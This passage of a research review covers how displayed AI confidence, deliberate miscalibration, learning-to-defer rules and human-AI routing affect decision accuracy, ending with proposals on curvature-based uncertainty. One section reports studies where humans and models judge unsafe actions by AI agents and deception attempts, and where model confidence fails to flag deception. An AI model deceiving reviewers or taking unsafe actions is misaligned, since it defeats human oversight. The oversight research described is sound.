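|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
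| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the differences were significant, although the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for errors caught, so one may be a copying error. A reader can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text of the question, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check this way. The probabilities ChatGPT-5 stated in its reply were also less informative, and were often very high for wrong answers.

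The paper's change of framing is a reason for caution. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, argued that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. The researchers dropped that framing in their August 2026 revision.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately distorted an AI's confidence to see whether people would notice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, they asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

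| Average confidence | AI suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from AI advice | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of 10 points in either direction thus removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, and most participants did not notice it. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognized the miscalibration. They followed fewer of the overconfident AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their final decisions were no better.

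*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted the AI's answers, half of them right, with confidence labelled high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by only 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. In the first set of puzzles, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and in the other it ranked them backwards. The experiment therefore mainly shows how much the quality of this ranking matters to people. A network whose confidence is 10 points too high everywhere would have a much milder problem than a reversed ranking.

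In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested the two problems separately. Over 50 rounds, 200 people saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether it was. The task asked which color of dot was most common, but there were equal numbers of each color, so people could not solve it themselves. The AI was right half the time.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy of judgments, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy of judgments, rounds 41–50 |
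|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the group that saw it failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model a person's belief $v$ that the AI is right, given a displayed confidence $c$, as

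$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is general trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the displayed number. When $b=0$, the formula is two-class temperature scaling with $w=1/T$. After each round, the model adjusts $b$ and $w$ in proportion to how far the belief was from the truth. In the overconfident group, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which lowered the person's belief that the AI was right from about 65% to 13% at a displayed confidence of 50%. The AI was almost never right at that confidence level.

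So people can partly correct for miscalibrated confidence themselves, as an engineer does with a fitted temperature, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.998, far above what Zhu and colleagues measured for image networks. Participants also had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's. They learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer, or never find out.

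### Learning to defer

Even a person who reads the model's confidence correctly needs to know something else, which is how likely a reviewer is to do better. This is the central idea of learning to defer, a line of research that trains systems to choose between a model and a person. Let $e_M(x)$ be the model's chance of error on case $x$ and $e_R(x)$ the reviewer's. The cost-based threshold of 0.8 assumed the same $e_R$ for every case. When it varies, and a review costs a fraction $c$ of an error, the best rule is to defer when

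$$e_M(x)-e_R(x)>c.$$

When only a limited number of cases can be reviewed, it is best to review those where this difference is largest. This would be the same as choosing the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong if reviewers were equally accurate on every case. They rarely are, as an example with two scans and time for one review illustrates.

| | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Expected errors if the reviewer takes this scan |
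|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A, blurred | 40% | 45% | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |
| Scan B, clear but unusual | 20% | 5% | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |

The model is less certain about scan A, but scan A should stay with the model. Sending it to the reviewer leads to more expected errors than the 0.60 with no review. The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this example and correctly ranks the scans by how likely the model is to be wrong. It leads to the wrong choice because it contains no information about the reviewer.

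Something similar happened in an experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and from more than 420 people on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, but people working without help were right only 28.4% of the time. Deferring all of those questions would have added errors. (The participants were not specialists, and experts might have done better on the science questions.)

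A system can estimate the reviewer's chance of error from past reviews of similar cases, or it can ask the reviewer to estimate it. Xu and colleagues tried a rule that uses the model's answer if its calibrated confidence is higher than the person's. This requires the person to answer every question first, so it can improve accuracy but doesn't save the person time.

It is also safer to record a reviewer's answer and confidence before showing them the AI's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the confidence an AI displays, so a reviewer who has already seen "95%" no longer gives an independent estimate. Deferring cases to reviewers can also change their accuracy, an effect that research on selective prediction often ignores, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). For example, a doctor who receives only difficult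 scans may tire sooner or start to expect disease in every scan.

The model's confidence can also be adjusted to suit the person who will use it. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people playing an online card game. People made better use of the AI when its confidence was better aligned with their own. Calibrating the AI's confidence at different levels of the players' own confidence improved both the alignment and the results. Ordinary temperature scaling cannot make this adjustment because it uses no information about the person.

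### Routing between people and current models

Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether such rules improve accuracy on tasks related to AI oversight, with disappointing results. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model alone was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the best routing rules reached 69.3%, a difference of about four questions and far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited the possible gain. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

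Choosing between human and AI answers could have improved accuracy more in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions by AI agents and attempts at deception. Majority-style votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect router that picked a right answer whenever either source had one would have reached 78.0%.

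Real routers achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test data for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better single source alone. They also found that better calibration did not necessarily help identify more errors. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini.

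On items that Sonnet got wrong, groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for groups working alone. This comparison was not a randomized test of the assistance, but its direction matches an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which seeing the model's two most likely answers significantly helped people only on questions that the model already got right. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may therefore be least useful on the cases that a good deferral score would send to them.

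### Curvature-based signals and human reviewers

None of these studies showed people a curvature-based score or used one to route cases in deployment. The studies came from searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web for work on displayed confidence, deliberate miscalibration, clinicians, and routing between people and AI. The searches did not specifically target Laplace or Hessian scores, so they may have missed an example.

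The closest case is a study by Shi and colleagues, who included SWAG-LoRA among their confidence signals for Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion weights. SWAG-LoRA applies SWAG to a low-rank adapter, so it never computes a Hessian. Shi and colleagues tested routing only on answers they had already collected, so no reviewer received a case because of its SWAG-LoRA score.

A raw Laplace variance would mean little to most reviewers. An engineer could translate it as Behzad and colleagues translated their decision tree, by grouping past cases with similar variance and showing the model's accuracy in each group. Unlike the figures in their experiment, this accuracy figure might sometimes be low when softmax confidence is high, and reviewers need a warning in those cases.

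Learning to defer suggests that Laplace variance might also help choose which cases people should review. A model may be unsure about a scan because the scan is blurred, or because its training data contained few scans like it. A blurred scan is hard for a doctor too, but the doctor may easily recognize a condition that was rare in the training data. Laplace variance is meant to reflect gaps in the training data, so among scans with the same chance of model error, those with higher variance might benefit more from review. AUROC would not reveal this advantage because it doesn't measure whether people can correct the model's errors. Testing for it requires people's answers to the same cases, which Shi and colleagues have collected for thousands of items. Researchers could fit a Laplace approximation to an adapter for one of the open models and check whether people correct more of its errors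 where the variance is high.
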